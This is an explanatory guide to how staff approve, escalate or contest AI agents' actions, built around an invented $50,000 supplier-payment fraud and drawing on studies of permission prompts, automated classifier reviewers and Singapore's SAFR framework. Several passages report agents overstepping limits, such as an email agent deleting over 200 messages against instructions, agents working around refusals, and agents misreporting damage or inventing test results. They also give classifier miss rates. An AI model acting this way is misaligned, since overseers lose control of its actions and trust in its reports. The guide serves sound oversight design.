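# Designing how staff accept, escalate or contest the risks of AI agents

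## What staff decide when an AI agent poses a risk

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through software tools. While a chatbot answers a question about invoices, an agent with the goal "pay this month's invoices" reads them, looks up the suppliers and sends the money. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes such a system as a large language model that turns the goal into a plan, plus an action layer that carries out the plan in other systems. Whoever sets the goal therefore hands over both the work and the judgement about how to do it.

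Each action an agent takes in another system, such as sending an email, running a command or making a payment, is a tool call. Most are harmless, but a few could seriously harm an organisation, so many products have a person check. A permission prompt is a screen that pauses the agent and asks a member of staff, the reviewer, to allow or refuse an action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a platform for scientific computing. Agents on the platform read logs and edit the user's own project files without asking. Before they write anywhere else, they show the proposed action and wait for a yes or no, because an agent that could write there freely could edit the file that holds its own permissions.

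The risks of using an AI agent depend on the job. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for agents used in 2,078 job tasks from a US government database. Erroneous actions by agents made up the largest category, at 30.6%. When the agent worked without a human, the scenarios tended to involve operational failures and financial losses. The scenarios are hypothetical, though 45 workers who rated a sample from their own jobs found them plausible (4.03 out of 5 on average). Staff can use them to decide which risks to look for, but they don't measure how often harm occurs.

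### An invented example: the supplier payment

We use one invented example throughout. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and emails, updates supplier records and issues payments through the company's bank. One morning it reads an email, apparently from a long-standing supplier, announcing a change of bank. A $50,000 invoice from that supplier is due. The agent proposes to change the bank details on the supplier's record and pay the invoice into the new account.

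The two tool calls differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. Anyone with access can restore the old account number in a minute, but money sent to a stranger's account may never come back. The email doesn't show whether the supplier has really changed banks or a fraudster is posing as the supplier. The scenario is plausible, as Computer Weekly's report on guidance from Singapore mentions agents that can update customer databases and process payments without direct human intervention.

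Four parties have a stake in the answer:

- The clerk runs the agent from day to day and sees its permission prompts.
- The finance manager has authority over large payments and changes to supplier records.
- The security team knows what payment fraud looks like and can check where the email came from.
- The owner of the agent answers for what it is for, which systems it can reach and which actions it must ask about.

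The prompt goes to the clerk, who knows less about fraud than the security team and has less authority than the finance manager. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight roles. In real-time oversight, someone halts or corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, someone redesigns the system after watching many cases. In compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts. The clerk does real-time oversight, and the agent's owner does mostly systemic oversight. The security team could do some of each. One person can hold several roles, so in a small company the finance manager might also own the agent.

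### Before, during and after the work

The clerk sees the prompt because of a decision made before deployment about what access the agent should have. In the example, the owner let it both edit bank details and send money. If the owner had limited it to accounts already on file, it could not have made the proposal. During the work, the narrower question is whether the agent may take this action now. Afterwards, someone judges whether the result was acceptable, perhaps the finance manager checking the bank statement or the supplier phoning about a missing payment.

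Researchers make much the same distinctions under other names. Passi and Singh distinguish steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. A legal talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, distinguishes design time, run time and inspection time.

People who work with agents seem to combine three kinds of control. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In that group, 50.5% said they set limits in advance, 69.2% that they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52.3% that they check the result at the end. The groups overlap, and 40.2% also reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring. These are self-reports from people in software, where backups and version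 control make many mistakes recoverable, and a payments clerk has less room to leave checking until later.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint that comes after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". They also audited 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts to see which controls a reader could identify. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 of them, the position of checkpoints in six, how to recover from a wrong action in two, and how to challenge one in a single document. Because they picked sources rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls that they don't publish, the audit can't show that the controls are missing. But it suggests that a buyer relying on public material would learn a good deal about what agents can do and very little about when anyone can stop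 them.

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI covers all three moments. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), begins with limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data. IMDA, the agency behind the framework, then calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The $50,000 payment would qualify for a checkpoint because it is both high-stakes and irreversible.

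### Accept, escalate, contest

Accepting means letting an action or permission go ahead and taking responsibility for its known risk. A clerk who clicks "allow" on a prompt that reads only "Pay $50,000 to this supplier?" has approved the payment but hasn't accepted the risk of paying into a new bank account, because nobody mentioned one.

Staff escalate when they pass the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge while the action is on hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as stopping the agent, sending the question to a higher authority, and resuming work only when that authority responds. If the clerk emails the finance manager after the money has been sent, the clerk is reporting the payment rather than escalating the decision.

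To contest is to dispute a risk judgement and have it reconsidered. The judgement might be a flag that seems wrong, an agent's approach to the task, or a colleague's acceptance of a risk. Writers on automated decisions usually use the word for people affected by those decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as information that the subject of a decision can use as a basis for demanding its revocation. That definition applies to decisions already made, but in a workplace the person contesting is usually an employee, and the action may still be pending. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", a standard that also suits the workplace and excludes a comment box that nobody reads.

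Most permission prompts let staff accept a risk but give them little room to escalate or contest it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 prompt users for approval during the work. The simplest prompts offer "allow" and "deny". The most common kind adds an option to remember the answer, such as "always allow". A few let the user edit the action, attach comments or choose among several levels of permission. None of the answers the paper lists lets a reviewer pass the question to a colleague or report that the warning is mistaken. A reviewer could use a comment for either purpose, but it would still need to reach someone able to act on it.

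Here is what a screen with two buttons does to the clerk's possible thoughts about the supplier payment.

| What the clerk thinks | Button | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I phoned the supplier, and the new account is theirs." | Allow | Nothing much, except the phone call |
| "This looks like fraud." | Deny | The reason, so the agent may look for another route |
| "I can't tell, and this isn't my decision." | Either | The finance manager never hears the question |
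| "The warning is wrong. We have paid into this account for two years." | Allow | The faulty warning returns with the next invoice |
| "The screen calls this low risk, and it isn't." | Deny | The next clerk sees the same rating |

In the third row, the log records a decision by a clerk who thought it wasn't theirs to make. If the clerk clicks "allow", the company appears to have human approval for a $50,000 payment, but the clerk was only guessing. In the last two rows, the clerk has noticed a fault in the risk judgement, but the owner, who could correct it, receives only an ordinary "allow" or "deny". Asking the finance manager in person may be enough in a small office, but it depends on the clerk's confidence and the manager being in, and it leaves no record for the next case.

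"Deny" is also ambiguous, because a single button doesn't show whether the person is refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Similarly, if the clerk refuses the change of bank details, the agent might create a second record for the same supplier, with the new account number, and propose paying that one.

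### What the clerk needs in order to decide well

Adding buttons helps only a reviewer who is able to use them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The psychologist Markus Langer, a co-author, helped to organise the 2025 seminar, which adopted the same four conditions.

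**Access to the facts.** The overseer needs to know enough about the situation, including what could remove the risk, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. The clerk would probably need to see that the account number is new, where the request came from and whether anyone has confirmed it with the supplier by calling a phone number already on file. The clerk also has to know that they can make that call.

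**Power to change the outcome.** Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If the finance manager routinely reverses the clerk's refusals so that suppliers get paid on time, the clerk has no real power to stop a payment. People who feel they have lost a real choice may also push back to regain it, a motive psychologists call reactance. An option can still be real if it is unattractive, as when the clerk can check one account only by holding up the day's payments.

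The overseer needs **self-control**, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention. The paper's example is a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A clerk who approves dozens of sound payments a day has a similar problem, because attention to a signal weakens as it repeats (habituation). Exhaustion weakens attention further.

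The overseer needs **fitting intentions**, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose job conflicts with their duty to check that the hiring software is fair. A clerk whose targets reward paying invoices on time has the same problem. If staff have to write a report when they refuse an action but not when they allow it, some will allow actions they would otherwise have stopped. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but argues that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

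On this view, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If the screen hid the change of account, then the clerk is not morally responsible for the loss, even if the log names them, and their click was not an acceptance in the full sense. The law may see it differently, and the authors caution against reading their definition as a legal one. Their argument is also conceptual. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, so the conditions are more useful for finding out why a workflow fails than for proving that one succeeds.

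### How people oversee agents in practice

*The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, shows how hard the first condition is to meet. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary lab work. The scientists set tasks, let the agents run without watching them continuously, and then examined the outputs and logs.

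In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all, but that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the results fell within the permitted tolerance. The team at first thought the agent had succeeded, and found the error only when they traced its steps. A checker could miss the error in the supplier payment in the same way, because the invoice shows as paid, for the right amount and on the right day, even though the money went to somebody else's account.

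In another case, the lead researcher used a simple plot to check quickly for errors. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs alternate, so the two lines on the plot should too. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The check is sensible, but it can miss some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code then runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

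The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agent beforehand. With sparse instructions, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions and, in one small trial, did slightly worse. Detailed instructions supplied much of the thinking that the scientists wanted to test, and the run cost more.

These findings come from a single laboratory, where the staff were experts whose job was to find faults in agents after the event. A clerk with a queue of invoices has less time and must decide before the payment goes out, so is unlikely to find the task easier. Passi and Singh attribute much of the trouble to builders' choices. In the systems they observed, builders put more effort into ways of intervening, such as approval prompts, than into helping people understand what the agent had done, partly because prompts are easier to build. The person overseeing the agent then risks becoming a "moral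 crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

They advise organisations to specify, before anyone relies on an agent, who can halt it, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest a result, and to count these tasks as part of those people's work. In the example, the clerk would need to know before the email arrives that the finance manager takes questions about changed bank details and that the security team can cut off the agent's access to the bank.

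## Choosing which risks go to a person

A clerk who knows whom to ask about a changed bank account still needs time to ask. Suppose the company adds agents until it has 20, each taking 30 actions an hour over an eight-hour day, for a total of 4,800 actions. Checking each one for 20 seconds, which is barely enough time to read the amount, would take about 27 hours of work a day, so four people would spend most of their day reading prompts. If only 2% of the actions go to a person, checking those 96 for three minutes each takes a little under five hours. Three minutes may be enough to find the supplier's old phone number and call it.

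Nobody checks the other 4,704 actions before they happen. If five of the day's actions would do real harm, the company is relying on its sorting to put those five among the 96. Sending more actions to reviewers soon gets expensive, because checking 5% already takes them 12 hours. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology chief at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

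There are three main ways to decide which actions go to a person. A person can approve every action. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each proposed action, can allow it, block it or send it to a person. Or someone can write rules in advance that allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. Many products combine these methods. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 let users write rules and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. They judged that approving each action gives strong protection but wears people out, and that no method in use is both safe and easy on the user.

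### What makes an action worth a person's time

Whether an agent's action goes to a person can depend on how bad it would be if the action went wrong, whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches people, money or systems outside the organisation, and whether anybody asked for it. Pan's list for banks is similar: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

Whether the request covers the action is the easiest question to overlook, because overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for, often looks like good service. A request to "pay this month's invoices" covers paying the supplier $50,000 but not changing where the supplier's money goes, even if the agent can't finish the job without doing so.

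Judging each tool call alone can also mislead. A change of bank details seems low-risk because it is easy to reverse and stays inside the company, but a payment to the new account can follow a second later. One remedy is to treat any payment to a recently changed account as a payment to a stranger. Similarly, a rule that allows $400 payments will allow 300 of them, totaling $120,000, unless it also has a daily limit.

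Once a company has answered these questions, it needs more outcomes than "allow" and "deny". On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a white paper that sets out four possible outcomes. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its action. MAS developed the framework with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

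*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes how the checkpoint works. Each proposed action comes with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software first checks that the agent is on the institution's register. It then compares the action with a rulebook, which can draw on company policy, regulation and the customer's instructions, and picks one of the four outcomes: auto-execute, observe, escalate or deny. "Observe" means the action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. "Escalate" covers any hand-over from the software to a person, including an ordinary permission prompt to the clerk. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

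Here is one way to apply the four outcomes to the payments agent.

| Proposed action | What matters most | SAFR outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Changes nothing | Auto-execute |
| Pay $400 to an account long on file | Small, requested, within the daily limit | Auto-execute |
| Correct a supplier's postal address | Nobody asked for it, but easy to undo | Observe |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not part of the request, and a payment may follow | Escalate |
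| Pay $50,000 into a new account | Large, external, perhaps irreversible | Escalate |
| Turn off the payment log | Would hide every later mistake | Deny |

"Observe" suits the postal address because someone can correct an error the next day. It would be a poor choice for the $50,000 payment, since with a flag on a completed payment the company only finds out sooner that the money has gone.

SAFR isn't binding. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a forecast of any. However, PYMNTS reports that MAS has confirmed that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising in August, cover agents. A company that wants to experiment can start from the open-source version of SAFR that MAS has since released (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*), but the institution still has to write the rulebook, which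 is the hardest part.

### When people write their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules in August 2026 and found that people who wrote them had less protection than people who answered a prompt for every action. Standing rules are attractive because they seem to be an easy way to cut 4,800 prompts to 96, and because a person can decide calmly, before the agent is waiting.

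The 113 participants were US residents who don't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
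- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

Participants saw the same descriptions of the actions but controlled them in different ways. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight actions to run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside those categories and ran without a prompt.

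| | Approve everything | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. The saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on, though it would probably grow over a longer period, since people write the rules once.

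The protection was weak mainly because most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules permitted 15. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead therefore had a person's explicit approval.

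That explains why the rules didn't help, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. They did worse because of how they answered the prompts. If they had approved those 199 actions at the same rate as the group that saw everything, about 61% of the overreach would have been blocked in total, which is no worse than the other group's result.

This may be partly because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could rule it out with "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't fully explain the result. At a prompt, 19 of the 35 people in the rules group approved the $12 insurance. That is 54% of the group even if everyone else refused, compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action one by one. Perhaps people who have written "ask me first" feel that they have already taken the precaution and read the prompt less carefully,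 but the trial has no data on participants' reasons.

The trial also can't show that writing the rules caused the weaker protection. The groups differed in who set the limits, when they decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw, so Yan compares whole designs rather than single features. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among participants assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the approve-everything group was similar, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of these participants had written rules. The day was also a simulation in which nobody could lose money.

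The definition of "overreach" is also open to question, because it covers any action that nobody had requested, including some that participants may have welcomed. Even in the group that had to approve every action, 88% agreed to the call to the airport, and it would be harsh to count all of those calls as failures of oversight. Reading private messages is a better test. In the same group, 35% approved it, which makes it hard to share Wang and colleagues' confidence that requiring approval for each action is a strong guarantee.

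Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that surveys its staff about a new permission screen could therefore get positive answers about a design that stops fewer actions.

Yan's categories were broad, and three of the four contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted well. The owner of the payments agent should write narrower rules, which are easier to commit to. "Allow payments up to $1,000 to accounts unchanged for 90 days" covers a great many invoices, and "never create a second record for an existing supplier" blocks one of the agent's possible workarounds. People in the trial also had to choose without knowing what the agent would do. Every private-data action turned out to be overreach, yet 23 of the 35 people had chosen "ask". The owner, by contrast, can test a draft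 rule on last month's log to see what it would have allowed, blocked or returned to the clerk.

Software might instead learn from the clerk's past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted people's decisions about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions. But a model can predict a decision accurately even when the decision is wrong. The study's participants often gave too much permission or too little, and a clerk who approves changed bank details without checking them would train the system to do the same.

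### A model as the first reviewer

An automated reviewer now makes most permission decisions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the tool sorts an agent's actions. Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do those allowed by a narrow standing rule. Edits to files inside the project also run, because version control makes them easy to review. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a separate classifier model. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

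The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover irreversible destruction and sending internal data out, as well as less obvious actions such as disabling logs, searching stored credentials for any that work, running code from unknown sources or skipping a review that protects shared systems. The classifier also compares the action with the request, which it interprets narrowly. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

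Anthropic built the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials, which apply even when an employee asks for an exception.

An ordinary block usually doesn't reach a person. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running unattended. These measures partly solve a problem described by one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, whose coding agent responded to refusals by quietly trying something else. However, an agent that gets past the classifier on its third attempt never triggers the fallback.

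Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and delete other pods, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. When someone asked for read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped all three actions. In each case, Claude was trying to finish its work, and nobody had attacked the system. Anthropic chose the examples, so they show what auto mode can catch but don't measure how often it does.

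On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases of overreach, it missed 17%. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. At 4,800 actions a day, the full process would mistakenly block roughly 19 actions, and the first check alone would block roughly 400. Because the sample of overreach cases is small, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. These error rates also come from coding, not payments.

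Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and in its later study auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the consent. It treated a vague request, or earlier approval of something similar, as permission for the current action. A payments reviewer could easily make the same mistake if the clerk had approved another supplier's change of bank the day before.

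Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the emails and files the agent reads or the agent's own explanations. Anthropic left these out so that planted instructions and plausible excuses couldn't sway the decision. In the example of the $50,000 payment, the classifier would receive a request to pay invoices and a tool call that changes a bank account, which is reason enough to block. But it couldn't distinguish a genuine change of bank from fraud. Reading the email wouldn't settle this, because a competent fraudster would make it convincing.

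Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts missing from the prompt, which no model can supply, however capable it is. Part of their case is out of date. In April 2026 they found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they took this as a sign that the industry had learned to rely on people. Auto mode now does roughly this kind of check by default. The argument about missing facts still seems right, though, and it suggests that a good use for the 2% is to send people the actions about which they can find out something the software can't, as the clerk can by phoning the supplier.

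### When during a task to ask

Designers must also decide when a person should check the agent's work on a long task. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When they found an error, they tended to retrace the agent's steps from the beginning to find where it went wrong, then correct the mistake and have the agent redo the rest. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the whole job by hand than work that way.

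Zhou and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem. Each check takes the user's time, but an unnoticed error wastes more time with every step the agent builds on it. Their model places the checks to minimise the expected total time for a correct result. For example, if each of ten steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, there is a 40% chance of at least one error and a 23% chance of one in the first five steps. A check after step five can save time by catching that early error before the agent spends five more steps on it.

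In a trial, 48 people each tried both scheduled checks and a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The best schedule depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, so a more reliable agent should need fewer checks.

That holds only for mistakes that someone can fix by redoing the work. If the payments agent matches 40 invoices to 40 suppliers, the clerk might save time by looking over the matches before the agent prepares the payments. The check on the $50,000, however, has to come before the money moves, even if it slows the whole task.

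### Putting the gate outside the agent

This sorting doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. Yan opens with the case of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab and used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly (2026) reports. It behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her real one, it deleted more than 200 emails.

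Yue described the incident in a post on X on 23 February 2026, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. Her screenshots show her ordering it to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. The promise was no more binding than her first instruction, because nothing outside the agent enforced either.

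An instruction in a prompt is only one of many pieces of text that a model takes into account, and the agent could delete emails the whole time. Wang and colleagues find the same weakness in products that keep their rules in a plain-language file for the agent to read, and they compare this approach to asking the agent to promise to behave. A real gate for payments is separate software that holds the bank login and forwards a payment only when a rule or a person has allowed it. An agent that misreads its instructions can then request a payment repeatedly but can't make it itself.

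Under SAFR, either the agent produces a record for checking before each action, or a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway is safer for an agent that might skip a step, unless the bank's system rejects any payment that arrives without a record.

A gate in the right place can still fail if it misidentifies what passes through it. Yan built a gate between an agent and its tools that uses a model to label each tool's likely consequences from its name and description. In a simulation, a "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut this to 11%, but didn't catch the model's confident mistakes. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

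The labels also apply to a tool rather than to each use of it, so a $40 payment gets the same label as a $50,000 one. A company with only a few dangerous tools would do better to label them by hand and base its rules on the amount and the account. Yan's gate sends the decision to a person whenever a rule is missing or the labelling fails. This is a sensible default if payments stay on hold until someone responds. The clerk should also be able to cut the gate's connection to the bank from a phone.

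## Showing the risk so that it can be judged

The gate has stopped the $50,000 payment, and the clerk is looking at this prompt:

> The payments agent wants to run:
>
> `create_payment(supplier=2207, invoice=1183, amount=50000.00)`
>
> Allow · Deny · Always allow for this supplier

Every detail in the prompt is accurate, and the clerk could not find the problem by rereading it. The command contains no account number, because the payment system takes that from the supplier's record. The agent changed the record a minute ago, after an equally short prompt that the clerk also allowed.

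To judge the payment, the clerk needs to know the original instruction, exactly what the agent is about to do, the combined effect of that action and its earlier ones, whether the payment can be reversed, and what is still unknown. This prompt describes only the agent's next action, and omits where the money will go.

### Why the next command isn't enough

Prompts like this one appear in real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

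The way users reviewed the agent's requests contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the agent asked for approval, but the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to answer sensibly. A few reports involved both.

In one example, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requests permission to run a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, replaces the word, and then searches the file for the old and new words. A programmer can work out that the script changes one word, but the permission prompt doesn't show this. The prompt does include an option to let Codex run that editing command in future without asking.

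Short commands can be even harder to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the command alone doesn't show people what they are approving. An ordinary build command can also trigger a hidden script that reads the user's login keys.

In all these cases the reviewer sees a command but needs to judge its effect, which often depends on something stored elsewhere. The payment command's effect also depends on an account number in another system.

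The facts on a prompt should come from the systems that hold the records and carry out the actions, because an agent's own description of the effect isn't reliable. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where a report recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results.

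The figure of 31 in 290 doesn't measure how often poor prompts cause harm, because people post reports when something has gone wrong, and nobody counted the uninformative prompts that led to no damage. The figure may also understate the problem, because Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to turn approval off, as many had in the other 80 reports.

Their own remedy is a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. Before the changes become permanent, the user sees a list of the files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. Similarly, a payments team could let the agent prepare a batch and, before any money leaves, show the clerk the names, amounts and account numbers exactly as the bank would receive them.

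### What people look for before they decide

In a study of software practitioners that appeared in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues also asked what people look for in a permission request. They chose the 18 interviewees for a range of roles and experience, and stopped interviewing when the last two raised no new themes. They then based the survey on recurring answers and shared it through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. These are some of the 107 respondents' answers about permissions.

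| The request | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | More likely to allow it | 98.1% |
| Runs in an isolated environment | More likely to allow it | 82.2% |
| Has clearly limited access | More likely to allow it | 81.3% |
| Writes, deletes or seeks extra privileges | Check it more carefully | 76.6% |
| Deletes files | Less likely to allow it | 69.2% |
| Doesn't match the task | Less likely to allow it | 67.3% |
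| Is unexpected | Check it more carefully | 63.6% |
| Involves sensitive data | Never allow it | 61.7% |

A reader can often tell that a command deletes something, but it is harder to tell whether the command matches the task, because the reader has to remember the instruction, and the person answering the prompt may not be the one who gave it. The interviewees also cared about being able to recover from a mistake. One relied on backups and version control because they were wary of deletions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how someone can roll the action back.

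Many people don't read the whole request. When they could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, 31.8% check which file the request names, and 25.2% concentrate on the command or title. Adding more text won't necessarily help, since 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's written reasoning because of time, fatigue or its length. A designer should assume that some reviewers will read only the title, and put the most unusual fact there.

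The respondents were volunteers who work in software and described their own habits, so a payments clerk might look for different things. People also don't always look for the right things. For example, 57.0% are more willing to allow a request when they trust the tool or its vendor, but that trust is weak evidence about any particular payment.

### Whether anyone can undo it

"Reversible" is a slippery word to put on a prompt. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, an action can be exactly undone only if it meets three conditions:

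- Someone has a full record of how things stood before.
- The person responsible can restore that state without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The change of bank details passes if the system keeps the old account number, the clerk has permission to restore it, and nobody has paid into the new account. The payment fails because an outsider has already received the money, and the clerk needs a bank's cooperation to recover it. A refund may make up for the loss, but it depends on the recipient or their bank.

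Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased work that someone else had added later. If the clerk restored yesterday's copy of the whole supplier record, a colleague's correction to the tax number could disappear along with the fraudulent account.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a coloured signal on each prompt: green for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo and red for those that are irreversible. Colours are quick to read, but people may not agree on which one applies. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 placed the tool at a less reversible level. Much of the disagreement concerned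 who could undo the change and whether an outsider might have seen it, so a sentence that answers those two questions is more useful than a colour.

### What the steps add up to

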